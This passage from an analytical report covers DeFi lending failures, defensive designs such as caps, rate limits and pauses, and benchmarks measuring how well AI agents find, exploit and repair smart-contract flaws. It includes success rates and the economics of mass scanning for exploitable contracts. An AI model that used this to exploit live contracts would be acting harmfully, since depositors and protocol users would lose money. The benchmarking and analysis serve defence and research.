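For 15 hours, USD0++ traded below the amount people could borrow against it, but by at most 0.66 percent. Buying $2 million of the token and pledging it as collateral would have cost about 0.96 percent in trading losses, so a large borrower could not profit by defaulting. Holders lost $23.5 million, borrowers $9.2 million and people who supplied liquidity to exchanges $5.7 million. A large run can therefore happen with almost no bad debt. Little of the lenders' money was frozen either, since most of those lenders withdrew.

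The USDC panic of March 2023, which followed the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, hurt borrowers on Aave rather than lenders because Aave used market pricing. Suppose a liquidator with a 5 percent bonus seized a borrower's USDC collateral when USDC traded at 88 cents. For each dollar of debt repaid, the liquidator received USDC worth $1.05 at that price and $1.19 once USDC recovered, so the borrower lost 19 cents to the liquidator. Almost none of the loss spread to lenders, because liquidators could act in time.

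A protocol can also pay for a small loss itself. According to TokenLogic, a squeeze in the price of the CRV token left Aave with about $1.9 million of bad debt in 2022, which Aave's treasury covered in full. The rsETH deficit is about 100 times larger.

Such cases are probably more typical than rsETH or xUSD. Li and Xu could price 30 families of pegged tokens that lost their pegs between August 2023 and August 2026. Lending markets in their study held 18 of these families, but only five of the 18 appear among the 15 lending-market events they found.

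Among the other falls, the stablecoin sUSD dropped to 24 cents and USDR to below 2 cents. Lenders may have used market prices or lent very little against these tokens, but Li and Xu do not say which. Even an event on the list can cost lenders little. When apxUSD fell to 75 cents in June 2026, its holders lost $128.4 million on paper, while losses in lending markets were about $50,000.

### Comparing the cases

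| Case | First failure | Speed | Main losses | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rsETH, April 2026 | Forged bridge message | Supply cap full in 15 minutes | Lenders $195.3M | Supply cap, then freezes |
| xUSD, November 2025 | Lost reserves | Borrowing peaked 11 days before the fall | Lenders $229.6M, holders $25.6M | Markets ran out of money |
| USR, March 2026 | Stolen key | Borrowing within a day | Holders $58.2M, borrowers $21.1M, lenders $8.9M | Little money available to borrow |
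| msUSD, June 2026 | Reserve checks ended | Main market empty 70 hours before the fall | Holders $18.4M, lenders $17.5M | Almost no money left to borrow |
| USD0++, January 2025 | Issuer cut the redemption value | 15 hours below the threshold | Holders $23.5M, borrowers $9.2M | Small fall in price |
| USDC, March 2023 | Panic about reserves | Brief fall | Borrowers; $0.3M of bad debt | Market pricing, and a recovery |
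| CRV, 2022 | Price squeeze | Not recorded | $1.9M of bad debt | Aave's treasury paid |

Only the rsETH and USR failures began with attacks, and neither thief needed a flaw in a lending protocol's code. The two attacks were much faster than the failures of xUSD and msUSD. People at Aave took 85 minutes to start freezing rsETH, which would have been quick for xUSD but was too slow for a theft that filled a supply cap in 15 minutes.

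Differences in lenders' losses seem to depend more on how much money was available to borrow than on the size of the first failure. The rsETH thief had access to some of the deepest pools in DeFi, while the people who pledged USR had access only to small markets and whatever money vaults supplied to them. This fits Li and Xu's model, but the pattern comes from a handful of failures that also differed in many other ways.

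The size of a loss also depends on the date and prices used to value it. At the lowest prices, holders of the tokens in the wider search had lost at least $614 million. By 10 September 2026, Li and Xu could still identify $104 million of that loss, although they could not price every token. The rsETH deficit is owed in Ether, so its dollar value changes every day. A figure from the first week may also include money that people recover years later.

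These records cannot be used to estimate how often a theft turns into a cascade, because Li and Xu reconstructed only cases where a token had already lost its peg and lending markets or their depositors were in trouble. Their search would miss a theft of any size from a protocol whose tokens nobody accepts as collateral. It also misses brief price errors, like the one on Aave in March 2026, because it includes only cases where an oracle overvalued a token for a full day. To estimate the chance that another exploit would spread, researchers would also need to count the exploits that stayed local.

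## Design studies: caps, separate markets and loss-absorbing capital

Ordinary borrowers want access to the same large pools of money that made the rsETH failure so costly, so limiting how much of that money a failed token can put at risk usually restricts sound lending too. In *Bottlenecked*, Chitra and colleagues calculate how much capital a lending system needs to serve its borrowers and still repay depositors when one kind of collateral fails. Tarun Chitra works for Gauntlet, a company that manages risk for lending protocols, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

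### Seven assets and seven accounts

The model has several types of collateral and several accounts with money to lend. A designer decides which types of collateral can back loans from which accounts. When a type fails, an attacker can use it to empty every account that accepts it, and none of the stolen money is recovered. A shared pool of junior capital then repays the accounts that lost money.

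Suppose there are seven types and seven accounts. Borrowers using any one type may want to borrow up to 1 unit of money, and all borrowers together may want up to 3 units.

With full separation, each type has its own account. Any type might need a whole unit, so every account must hold one. That takes 7 units of lending capital, although borrowers never use more than 3 at once. A failure can empty only one account, so 1 unit of junior capital is enough.

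With open access, every type can borrow from every account. The accounts need only 3 units in total, but one failed type can take all 3, so the system also needs 3 units of junior capital.

Chitra and colleagues propose a sparse design between these extremes. Each account holds half a unit, each type can borrow from three accounts, and any two types have exactly one account in common. One type can reach 1.5 units, two types can reach 2.5, and any three can reach at least 3. These amounts are enough for every permitted combination of requests. The design needs 3.5 units of lending capital and 1.5 of junior capital, for a total of 5 units, compared with 8 for separation and 6 for open access.

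The smallest total isn't always the cheapest, because suppliers of junior capital usually want a higher return for the extra risk. On these figures, the sparse design is the cheapest of the three if junior capital costs between one-third and seven times what lending capital costs. Chitra and colleagues assume a ratio of three in their tests, but they have no market price to support it.

The saving also depends on sharing the junior capital across accounts. If each account needed its own reserve, the sparse design would take 3.5 units of each kind of capital, or 7 in all, which is more than open access would need. Real reserves often have similar limits, as Aave's Ethereum-only WETH reserve did.

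### Why the cost grows with the square root

Chitra and colleagues prove that no design can keep both spare lending capital and junior capital low as the system grows. Spare lending capital is the amount beyond what borrowers use at the peak, and junior capital is the amount needed to cover what one failed type can reach. Reducing either one increases the other, and their product must grow roughly in step with the number of types.

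The sum of two numbers with a fixed product is smallest when they are equal. The total cost is therefore lowest when each cost is roughly proportional to the square root of the number of types, and suitable sparse designs achieve this. If the number of types rises a hundredfold, the extra cost of these designs rises about tenfold, while the extra cost of separation or open access rises about a hundredfold.

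The result assumes that the number of accounts and the total demand for loans grow in step with the number of types. It also assumes that the accounts have spare capacity and that the price of additional capital stays within fixed limits. Finally, it assumes that only one type fails at a time and that the shared junior capital can repay any account.

The system must also have a whole batch of loan requests before it divides the money. In practice, borrowers arrive one at a time, and early loans from the wrong accounts can leave a later borrower short even when the accounts together held enough for everyone.

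The model's treatment of deposit receipts is a more serious problem for DeFi. If people can use a receipt from one account as collateral elsewhere, a failed type may reach accounts that were closed to it. If the failure can spread through the whole network this way before anyone intervenes, the square-root advantage disappears. To prevent this, protocols would have to track where borrowing power originally came from, even after tokens have passed through several contracts.

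### When several sources fail together

A larger example has 57 types, 57 accounts and total demand of 16 units. Chitra and colleagues calculate how much junior capital the sparse design needs when several types fail together. The figures for the other two designs follow from the same rules.

| Design | Lending capital | Junior capital, 1 failure | 2 failures | 4 failures | 8 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
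| Full separation | 57 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Open access | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Sparse | 19.4 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 9.9 | 19.4 |

The sparse design still needs the least total capital with four failures. With eight failures, the worst combination can reach every account, and the sparse design needs 38.8 units in total, more than the 32 needed under open access. The designer therefore has to know which tokens depend on the same bridge or oracle, because treating them as independent would leave too little junior capital.

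In a smaller test with three types, the sparse design cost 25 percent less than either alternative. That advantage disappeared when two sources failed together or when demand was very uneven.

Chitra and colleagues tested their redesigned networks on historical debt records from three groups of Morpho markets, associated with Usual, Resolv and Kelp, using 22 dates for each group. The networks cost at most about 1.5 percent less than full separation. The headline saving of 34.5 percent is the largest gain over open access. Separation did well because borrowing against the different collateral types tended to be high at the same time, so separate accounts left little money idle. In the Resolv group, one type also accounted for about 85 percent of the borrowing limits.

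A follow-up test was more favourable to the sparse designs. Chitra and colleagues fixed each design the day before the event and checked whether it could meet demand on each of the next 15 days. For Resolv and Kelp, the sparse designs met demand every day, while separate markets fell short every day. For Usual, both met demand on only seven days. Some shortages were trivial, but the largest in the Kelp group was 989 WETH. Shared access may mainly provide flexibility when demand shifts from one type to another, while saving little capital.

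The method can also let some types become more dangerous, because it minimises only the largest loss that any type could cause. In the Kelp group, the redesign left the largest possible loss at 43,424 WETH but raised the loss that a failure of Kelp's own collateral could cause from 496 to 37,743 WETH. The junior capital would have covered that loss in the model, but in reality lenders would have been far more exposed to the token that failed the next day.

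### Supply caps

A strict enough cap could do better than all three designs. Suppose the seven-type system has open access, but no type can take more than 1 unit over the whole period, even if its borrowers repay and borrow again. The system then needs 3 units of lending capital and only 1 of junior capital.

Ordinary supply caps don't give this protection. Room under a cap may reopen when someone withdraws collateral, and each cap covers only one market, which is why the rsETH thief could continue on Compound. To cap total losses, every market would have to count the same source against one shared limit.

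Caps also need frequent adjustment. *Institutionalizing risk curation in decentralized credit* describes an analysis by Heimbach and colleagues of the 2022 squeeze in the CRV token, when about a third of the circulating supply was available to borrow on Aave. They concluded that a large shared protocol must either limit borrowing of each token or appoint a manager who can change the rules quickly. Tight limits turn away sound borrowers, while a manager is a central party that depositors must trust. Votes by token holders avoid relying on a manager but tend to be slow. Aave's second version changed its main risk settings only 13 times in two years.

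Separate markets seem to leave less money idle than the seven-account example suggests. Between October 2024 and November 2025, outstanding loans averaged 97 percent of total value locked on Silo and 84 percent on Euler, compared with roughly 58 to 67 percent on Aave and Morpho. *Institutionalizing risk curation* attributes the high figures to isolation, which lets managers take more risk without exposing the rest of the system. That explanation is incomplete, because Morpho also uses isolated markets. High utilisation leaves little liquidity to meet a run like the one on msUSD.

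### Limits on bridges and token issuers

A limit at the bridge can reduce a theft before the stolen tokens reach lenders. In *Lessons Not Learned*, Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026) collected 72 bridge incidents from June 2021 to July 2026, with losses totalling $3.52 billion, and replayed attacks in a model under different protections. They work for the Monad Foundation, and their tools rate bridged tokens on the Monad blockchain.

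A withdrawal rate limit allows a certain amount to leave at once and then refills slowly. Combined with an emergency stop, it keeps the loss below

min(V, C₀ + rΔ),

where V is the money in the bridge, C₀ is the initial allowance, r is the refill rate and Δ is the time until someone stops the bridge. With an allowance of $1 million that refills at $1 million a day, and a stop after one hour, a thief gets at most $1.04 million. In the replay, these two controls reduced total losses to $123 million, a 28.6-fold reduction.

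The reduction is this large because the limit is very strict. Kelp's bridge backed about $380 million of rsETH copies at April prices, so holders would have needed over a year to withdraw everything at $1 million a day. A daily limit of 5 percent of the backing, which qualifies for Ahmadvand and colleagues' highest score, would have let all holders withdraw in about 20 days. It would also have let the thief take about $19 million in a day, still far less than the actual theft.

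Assuming a stop after one hour may also be optimistic. Elem and Talmon (2026) note in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* that the theft of about $625 million from the Ronin bridge went unnoticed for six days. Even with detection that slow, the same $1 million limit would have kept the loss to about $7 million.

The limit doesn't protect funds if the thief can remove it. Ahmadvand and colleagues found seven attacks with known timing in which someone first changed a bridge's owner, code or other privileged settings. In four of them, the theft followed within an hour. They recommend a 48-hour delay on such changes, though that could also delay an urgent repair.

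Rate limits also affect honest users, who can be left waiting when a thief or panicking users exhaust the allowance. Liquidators may pay less for collateral they can't redeem quickly, which could leave lenders with more bad debt. *ASAS-BridgeAMM* (2026) proposes a bridge that tightens its limits only under stress, using delays in messages between blockchains as a warning sign. In a replay of 547 days of history, worst-case insolvency was 73 percent lower. However, a forged message that arrives on time might not trigger the warning.

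Limits on issuing tokens could have restricted the USR thief, provided the stolen key couldn't also raise the limit. They wouldn't have stopped the theft from Kelp's bridge, which released existing tokens. Ahmadvand and colleagues combine issuance and withdrawal limits in one allowance, so their results don't show how much an issuance limit achieves alone. An issuance limit also prevents an issuer from meeting a sudden rise in genuine demand, and setting it high enough to avoid this removes most of the protection.

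### Several independent verifiers

Kelp's bridge released tokens when a single verifier approved a message. Requiring several approvals makes it harder to get a forged message approved, but only if the verifiers are independent. Ronin required five of nine signatures, but the thief had obtained five keys. In 11 of the 72 incidents, thieves controlled enough signing keys to approve a withdrawal, and those 11 incidents cost about $1.1 billion in total.

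Verifiers with separate blockchain addresses may still belong to the same organisation, rent servers through the same account or get their data from the same provider, so that one mistake or break-in affects them all. Even independent verifiers can't stop a bridge from releasing money if the release is caused by a flaw in the bridge's own code.

Requiring more approvals also makes a bridge easier to block. If six of nine verifiers must agree, withdrawals stop when any four are offline, whereas a five-of-nine rule still allows withdrawals with four offline.

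Lenders can check some of a bridge's security settings before they accept its tokens. Ahmadvand and colleagues examined 29 incidents in which the bridge's code worked as written but its keys, verifiers or other arrangements were weak. In 21 of these incidents, which accounted for $1.34 billion of the $1.59 billion lost, the weakness was visible on the blockchain before the attack. The test covers only bridges that thieves attacked, so it can't show how often the same warning would be a false alarm.

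### Emergency pauses

Elem and Talmon studied 705 incidents, examined 52 emergency interventions in detail and gave each intervention a success score. In 2025, validators on the Sui blockchain froze $162 million of the $220 million stolen from the exchange Cetus, an intervention that scored 73 percent.

| Who can intervene | Cases | Typical response | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed group of keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38% |
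| An appointed council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54% |
| A community vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

These scores don't show that voting is the best way to stop a theft. The five cases decided by vote include recoveries of money that was already frozen. Keyholders may score low because they face the fastest attacks. Elem and Talmon favour councils with limited powers, which is a reasonable compromise, but nine cases are too few to show that councils are better at containing losses.

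Even the typical 30-minute response would have come after the rsETH thief filled Aave's supply cap. A pause works better alongside a cap or rate limit, which reduces the damage while people decide what to do.

Narrow pauses seem to work about as well as broad ones. Interventions that affected only certain accounts or features had an average success of 43.5 percent, compared with 40.4 percent for those that stopped a whole protocol or blockchain. Narrow pauses also interrupt fewer honest users, though they can leave gaps. The Sonic blockchain froze suspected thieves' accounts after an attack on the exchange Balancer in November 2025, but the thief still moved 78.5 percent of the money by another route.

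The same power lets its holder, or a thief who steals the key, freeze funds for a bad reason. According to a survey that Elem and Talmon cite, 16 of 166 blockchains had active functions for freezing funds, and another 19 could add them with small changes. Ahmadvand and colleagues treat an indefinite pause as a denial of withdrawal and lower a bridge's score if a pause has no automatic end and no way for users to leave.

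Giving up emergency powers too early can also increase losses. Some older Balancer pools had a pause function that expired after a fixed time. When thieves attacked in November 2025, nobody could pause those pools, but the team could still pause newer ones and limit the loss. The staking service StakeWise used its emergency powers to recover $20.7 million after the same attack, then started a vote to give up those powers. Elem and Talmon suggest that such powers should end only after specific security checks.

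They also try to price central control by multiplying a protocol's market value by a discount that depends on community opinion. Their evidence for this formula is an automated reading of 271 online posts, which can measure the tone of a discussion but not how much less people would pay for a protocol that someone can freeze.

### Proving that a combination is safe

Caps and pauses limit a loss once something has gone wrong. Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino (2026), in *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions*, instead test whether connecting contracts creates a new way to lose money. They compare the most an attacker could take from a new contract by using that contract alone with the most the attacker could take by also using every other contract on the blockchain. If the two amounts are the same, the connections add no danger. They introduced this idea in *DeFi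 composability as MEV non-interference* (2023).

In one example, a contract pays 10 Ether if a token reaches a certain price. An attacker who can use only that contract can take nothing. If the contract gets its price from an automated exchange, a wealthy attacker can distort the price by trading there and take the 10 Ether. If the price comes from an oracle whose owner sets it, trading on the exchange doesn't help the attacker. A lending pool is likewise vulnerable to this manipulation if it uses an exchange price, but not if the oracle's owner sets the price.

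A new contract passes if it doesn't use any existing contracts, or if even a very wealthy attacker can't change what it reads from them. It still passes after other people add more contracts, as long as the new contract and those it depends on treat all callers alike. This matters because DeFi protocols can't control who builds on them.

An earlier definition, from *Clockwork Finance* by Babel and colleagues, compares how much attackers can gain across the whole blockchain before and after the new contract joins. A contract could pass this test even though an attacker could empty it, if the attack used up an equally profitable opportunity elsewhere. Bartoletti and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only losses from the new contract.

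Passing their test doesn't make a contract safe in general. A contract that lets anyone withdraw all its money passes, because its connections to other contracts don't increase the loss. If the owner sets the price, the pool also depends on the owner's honesty and the security of the owner's key.

The calculations also assume that each token's true value stays fixed during an attack. Suppose a pool lends 80 units against 100 units of rsETH that have lost their backing. In the model, the collateral is still worth 100, so the pool appears to gain 20. The test can help protect lenders against price manipulation, but it would miss the kind of loss that rsETH caused.

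### Whether depositors are paid for the risk

Depositors bear the loss when these protections fall short. *Pricing the DeFi Tail* (Bundi, 2026) examines whether protocols hold enough capital to protect depositors, or pay them enough interest to compensate for the risk. It uses 1,075 incidents between February 2020 and May 2026, with losses of $9.45 billion before recoveries.

Bundi uses a method that banks once used to set capital for fraud, technical failures and similar losses. It estimates how often losses occur and how large they are, then simulates many years of losses. The benchmark is the annual loss that a sector should exceed only once in a thousand years. For lending protocols, this is 18 percent of total value locked.

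Of the ten largest lending protocols in June 2026, four disclosed a reserve for such losses. Each reserve was larger than the protocol's expected annual loss, but on average the reserves covered only about 5 percent of the capital the benchmark required. Aave had $360 million against a requirement of $4 billion.

The 18 percent figure is very uncertain. When Bundi repeated the estimate on simulated data, the middle half of the results ran from 3.2 to 18.9 percent. A less severe benchmark, exceeded once in a hundred years, requires only 5 percent, and the four reserves would cover about 31 percent of that requirement. Reserves look too small by both standards, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how rare a disaster they are meant to cover.

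Depositors earned little for taking this risk. At the six protocols without a reserve, stablecoin deposits paid on average 0.54 percentage points more than short-term US government debt. This roughly matched the expected annual loss of 0.55 points, so depositors earned nothing extra for the chance of a much larger loss. Three of the six paid less than government debt, as did all four protocols with reserves.

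Bundi also compares this extra interest with the capital requirement, which exaggerates the shortfall because capital is money set aside, not an annual fee. If investors wanted a 10 percent annual return on capital worth 18 percent of deposits, the cost would be 1.8 percent of deposits a year. That is still over three times the average premium at protocols without a reserve.

The median protocol without a reserve paid depositors 1.25 percentage points more than the median one with a reserve. The gap is consistent with depositors accepting lower interest in return for protection. But the protocols with reserves are also the largest and oldest, and interest rates depend on demand for loans. Ten protocols are too few to separate these explanations.

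Bundi recommends that protocols, or the apps people use to access them, publish past losses and the size of any reserve. Depositors would also need to know where the reserve is held, because existing reserves sit within the same smart contract systems they protect, and one flaw could damage both. A recovery fund shared by several protocols could reduce that risk, though it would need enough money to cover several failures at once. Bundi's model doesn't estimate that amount, because it treats loss sizes as independent and doesn't follow a failure from one protocol to the next.

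## Controlled tests of AI agents on smart contracts

Estimates of how much capital protocols need, such as Bundi's, depend on how often thefts have happened. That record may be a poor guide if AI agents can now find exploitable flaws cheaply. Researchers measure this ability by letting agents attack contracts on a private copy of a blockchain, where no real money can move.

### The SCONE-bench baseline

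Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench in December 2025, after a project run by the AI company Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme. This benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, uses 405 contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, an agent gets an hour and a copy of the blockchain from a chosen moment in the past. It succeeds if its balance grows by at least 0.1 Ether, or 0.1 BNB on the Binance Smart Chain.

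Ten models, given eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money. Many of the real thefts were public knowledge before the models' training data ended, so a model could have remembered an attack instead of working it out. Of the 34 contracts whose real thefts came after that point, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 and took a simulated $4.6 million.

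Two flaws accounted for 92 percent of the money taken in the 19 successful exploits. Over the previous year, the share of recent contracts that agents could exploit had risen 28-fold, from 2 to 56 percent, while the amount they could take had risen about 900-fold, from $5,000 to $4.6 million. The amount grew much faster because a few contracts held most of the money. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount taken depended mainly on how much a contract held and had no clear relationship with the complexity of its code. It also depended on how thoroughly an agent exploited a flaw. GPT-5 took $1.12 million using one flaw, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it found more places to use the same flaw.

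Testing agents on contracts that thieves have already robbed can't show how often they would find flaws in ordinary contracts, so the researchers ran two models on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's scan cost $3,476. Other people found the flaws too. A volunteer rescued the money exposed by one, and a thief used the other to take about $1,000 four days after the agent had found it.

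### Newer models and newer contracts

Anthropic repeated the test in May 2026 with 12 exploits reported after 1 January, later than the training data of any model it tested. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release, succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million. The next best model took about $20 million. Much of the difference came from two contracts, one that only Mythos Preview could exploit and one that only Mythos Preview and one other model could.

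Takings had doubled about every 1.3 months in the year before the December study. Cheng and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 0.7 months for Anthropic's models from Opus 4.5 onwards. That estimate is based on a few models and 12 contracts, so one more solved high-value contract can change it a great deal. The rate also can't continue on this set of contracts, because Mythos Preview has already solved them all and could only improve by taking more from each.

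A test in March 2026 had produced very different results. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, collected 22 thefts that happened after the release of every model they tested. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases they could grade. But when each of five agents had up to six hours to exploit each of the 22 contracts, none made a profit on any of them.

Better models explain only part of this gap. Opus 4.5 is older than the best models in the March test, but it had already exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts in SCONE-bench. The conditions also differed. SCONE-bench gives an agent a million Ether or BNB to start with and counts the best of eight attempts, while Peng and colleagues made agents prepare the tokens for the attack themselves. The zero result is weak evidence of what agents could do in March, but it shows how much the conditions matter. Anthropic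 sells models and Zhou works for BlockSec, a blockchain security company, so each side also has an interest in its findings.

Multi-step attacks were still difficult for agents that spring. In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Park and Gleason tested GPT-5.4 for the investment firm a16z on 20 past cases of price manipulation. The agent succeeded in 10 cases at first, but it had been looking up records of the real attacks. Without those records, it succeeded in two. Guidance based on the same 20 incidents raised the figure to 14. In every failed case, the agent had found the flaw but couldn't turn it into a profitable attack.

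Agents also had trouble when they had to work across several contracts. In Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026), *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*, three agents correctly identified the underlying flaw in 23.5 percent of tests on 387 vulnerable contracts. When the researchers spread each contract's code over several blockchain addresses, the figure fell to 6.6 percent. The agents often found the additional contracts but still missed the flaw. The researchers propose this arrangement as a defence, but it would also slow volunteers who look for flaws to report.

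These scores will soon be out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes them as two versions of its most capable model at the time. Fable, the generally available version, has safeguards against certain cybersecurity tasks. The spring scores are best read as a minimum for what the strongest models could do by late 2026, but not for what any customer could get a public model to do.

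### Attack compared with repair

Two benchmarks test agents on both exploiting and repairing flaws, and agents score lower on repair in both. They could make protocols safer if they were as good at repairing flaws as at exploiting them.

OpenAI built EVMbench with the crypto investment firm Paradigm from flaws found in 40 security audits. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports an exploitation score of 71.0 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with 33.3 percent for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, GPT-5.3-Codex fixed 41.5 percent of flaws, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection score, 45.6 percent. TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts* reports that the repair and exploitation tests use smaller sets of flaws than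 the detection test, so these percentages aren't all shares of the same total.

OpenAI suggests that agents are well suited to exploiting smart contracts because the goal is clear, so they keep trying until they have drained the funds. An agent looking for flaws sometimes stops after finding one.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) tested agents on real thefts instead of audit findings. The benchmark covers 541 incidents on nine blockchains. In the detection task, the agent has to name both the type of flaw and the function that contains it. In the exploitation task, it already has this information, and its score is the share of the real thief's profit that it takes. In the repair task, it also gets a record of the attack, and it scores only if its new code blocks the attack while past legitimate transactions still work. The table shows four of the ten agents, each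 listed by the model it used.

| Model | Detection | Exploitation | Repair | Cost per exploitation case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% | $2.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.8% | 42.3% | 21.3% | $4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.2% | 20.2% | 1.1% | $14.92 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.6% | 36.6% | 7.4% | $0.37 |

The gap between exploitation and repair depends partly on the scoring, because an agent gets partial credit for taking some of the money but none for a partial repair. GPT-5.5 blocked the attack in 47.9 percent of repair cases, slightly above its exploitation score, but about half of those repairs broke legitimate transactions. Gemini blocked 98.9 percent of attacks, but its repairs nearly always broke ordinary use. Such a repair is useless as a permanent fix, although in an emergency it would work much like a pause.

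Results from the two benchmarks suggest different reasons why repair is hard. Peng and colleagues point out that GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2 percent of flaws in EVMbench when told which mechanism was broken, so most of the difficulty lay in finding the flaw. In CyberChainBench, agents had the flaw's location and still usually failed to repair it. One likely reason is that CyberChainBench replays real transactions, which can expose side effects that a project's own tests miss. If so, developers who rely on their test suites to check an agent's repairs could introduce new failures.

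Many contracts can't be repaired after launch. Only 153 of the 541 in CyberChainBench had a design that lets someone replace the code. For the others, finding a flaw helps defenders only if the developers find it before launch or users can move their money out in time, while attackers can still exploit a flaw they find after launch.

### What a scan costs and what it brings in

A thief who scans contracts at random pays for every contract but earns money only from the few with a flaw that the agent can exploit. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, write the expected profit per contract as

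ρ × P × S × R − C.

Here ρ is the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw, P is the chance that the agent finishes before the opportunity closes, S is its success rate on flawed contracts, R is the average amount taken, and C is the cost of one scan.

In the SCONE-bench scan, GPT-5 cost $1.22 per contract and found two flaws in 2,849 contracts, worth an average of $1,847 each. Revenue was therefore about $1.30 per contract, leaving a profit of 8 cents per contract, or roughly $218 for the whole scan. The scan would have lost money if the agent had missed either flaw, so two finds are far too few to establish that scanning is profitable.

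At $1.22 a scan and two finds in 2,849 scans, an exploit has to bring in $1,738 on average to cover the cost of finding it. If a scan cost 12 cents and the agent found flaws at the same rate, about $170 would be enough. Contracts that hold too little to interest a skilled human thief would then be worth attacking. There are many such contracts; Xiao and colleagues excluded more than 20,000 otherwise suitable contracts because exchanges held less than $1,000 of their tokens.

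Old contracts also come into range as models improve, because a better model has a higher S. A contract stays at the same address with the same code for as long as the blockchain runs, so one that survived last year's scans may be worth scanning again.

The cost of producing exploits with AI has been falling quickly. Over four generations of Claude models, the text a model had to process to produce a successful exploit fell by about two-thirds in under six months. In CyberChainBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 84 percent of GPT-5.5's exploitation score at 15 percent of the cost.

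Defenders can run the same scans, but they may earn less from them. Gervais and Zhou tested six models from mid-2025, at a cost of $0.01 to $3.59 per attempt. If one contract in 1,000 has a flaw of the kind they studied, an attacker breaks even when an exploit is worth $6,000, while a defender needs one worth $60,000. This tenfold difference would follow if the reward for reporting a flaw were a tenth of what a thief could take. The gap applies to outsiders who search many contracts for rewards. A protocol's own developers need to scan only their own contracts, and can weigh the few dollars this costs against all the money those contracts will hold.

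Gervais and Zhou also estimated how a late start affects a defender's chance of success, based on how long past flaws had stayed open before a thief used them. The paper's summary exaggerates the effect by comparing 86–89 percent with no delay to 6–21 percent after a week, because only the second range accounts for runs in which the agent fails to produce an exploit. Measured consistently, a week's delay reduces the share of runs that finish in time from nearly 90 percent to about 39 percent, and the best model's overall chance of success from 46.5 to 21 percent. The data come from a period when thieves mostly lacked such agents, so flaws may now stay open for less time.

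### What the tests leave out

Researchers find it hard to rule out that models memorised the test incidents during training. In CyberChainBench, Opus 4.7's detection score was 36.3 percent on incidents before 2025 and 20.9 percent on later ones. Its exploitation score fell less, from 44.9 to 38.8 percent. The benchmark treats all incidents from 2025 onwards as unseen by the models. But OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that reviewed EVMbench, dates the end of the training data to May 2025 for Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, both of which CyberChainBench tested. Some of the incidents it counts as new may therefore have been in those models' training data.

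EVMbench has a larger problem of this kind, because about 36 of its 40 audits predate August 2025. OpenZeppelin checked some of the newer audits and judged that at least four flaws labelled as serious couldn't be exploited. An agent would have lost marks for correctly ignoring them. Anthropic's May test used a cleaner but very small sample of 12 contracts.

Apart from the SCONE-bench scan, these tests use contracts known or believed to have a flaw, so a perfect score doesn't mean that an agent could break any contract. The scan covered small, recently launched tokens, and its results may not apply to a large lending protocol or bridge that many experts have examined. OpenAI makes a similar point about heavily used contracts. The tests therefore don't estimate the chance that a particular protocol has an exploitable flaw, which is also missing from the exposure maps.

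Simulated takings are also a rough guide to real ones. SCONE-bench agents have to sell stolen tokens for Ether or BNB on copied exchanges, so the depth of those exchanges limits what they get. But the researchers then convert the proceeds into dollars at the market rate, as if selling them would not move the price. The simulation also leaves out other attackers who might act first and keyholders who might pause the protocol. These simplifications can make the figures too high, but the figures can also be too low. In one case from 2023, Gervais and Zhou's agent took about $10,000 from a contract that had lost $8.6 million in the real attack.

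These tests leave out some kinds of theft. Xiao and colleagues excluded attacks that used stolen keys or deceived people. Nearly all the attacks in CyberChainBench take place in a single transaction, and EVMbench covers only one blockchain at a time. Yet the failure of USR began with a stolen key, and that of rsETH with a forged message between blockchains. For stolen keys, tests on ordinary software may be more relevant, because thieves can get keys by breaking into a company's computers. In one such test, described by Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks, while Opus 4.6 did so in 15.

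These tests also leave out losses that follow the theft. A test that included the bridge in the invented chain would record the $100 million stolen from it but not the lending pool's $22 million of bad debt or the vault's frozen deposits. Two exploits that took the same amount would get the same score even if one hit a token that no lending market accepts as collateral and the other hit a token that dozens accept. To measure the difference, researchers would have to keep the simulation running after the theft and track what happened to everyone else's money.

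## Evidence of AI use in real attacks and defence

AI agents that can steal from a copy of a contract in a test could also steal from a live one. If thieves use them, real thefts should have changed. Thefts did become more frequent in 2026, but it is much harder to tell whether AI is the reason, because a blockchain records what a thief did but not how the thief found the flaw.

### Counting incidents and counting money

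Sentora's *Ecosystem Stress Test*, a newsletter for institutional investors, counts 68 DeFi exploits in the first four months of 2026, based on records from the data site DefiLlama. It counts 111 in all of 2025 and about 85 a year from 2021 to 2024. At the 2025 rate, four months would have brought 37 exploits. If exploits happened independently of each other at that rate, a four-month total above 50 would be rare.

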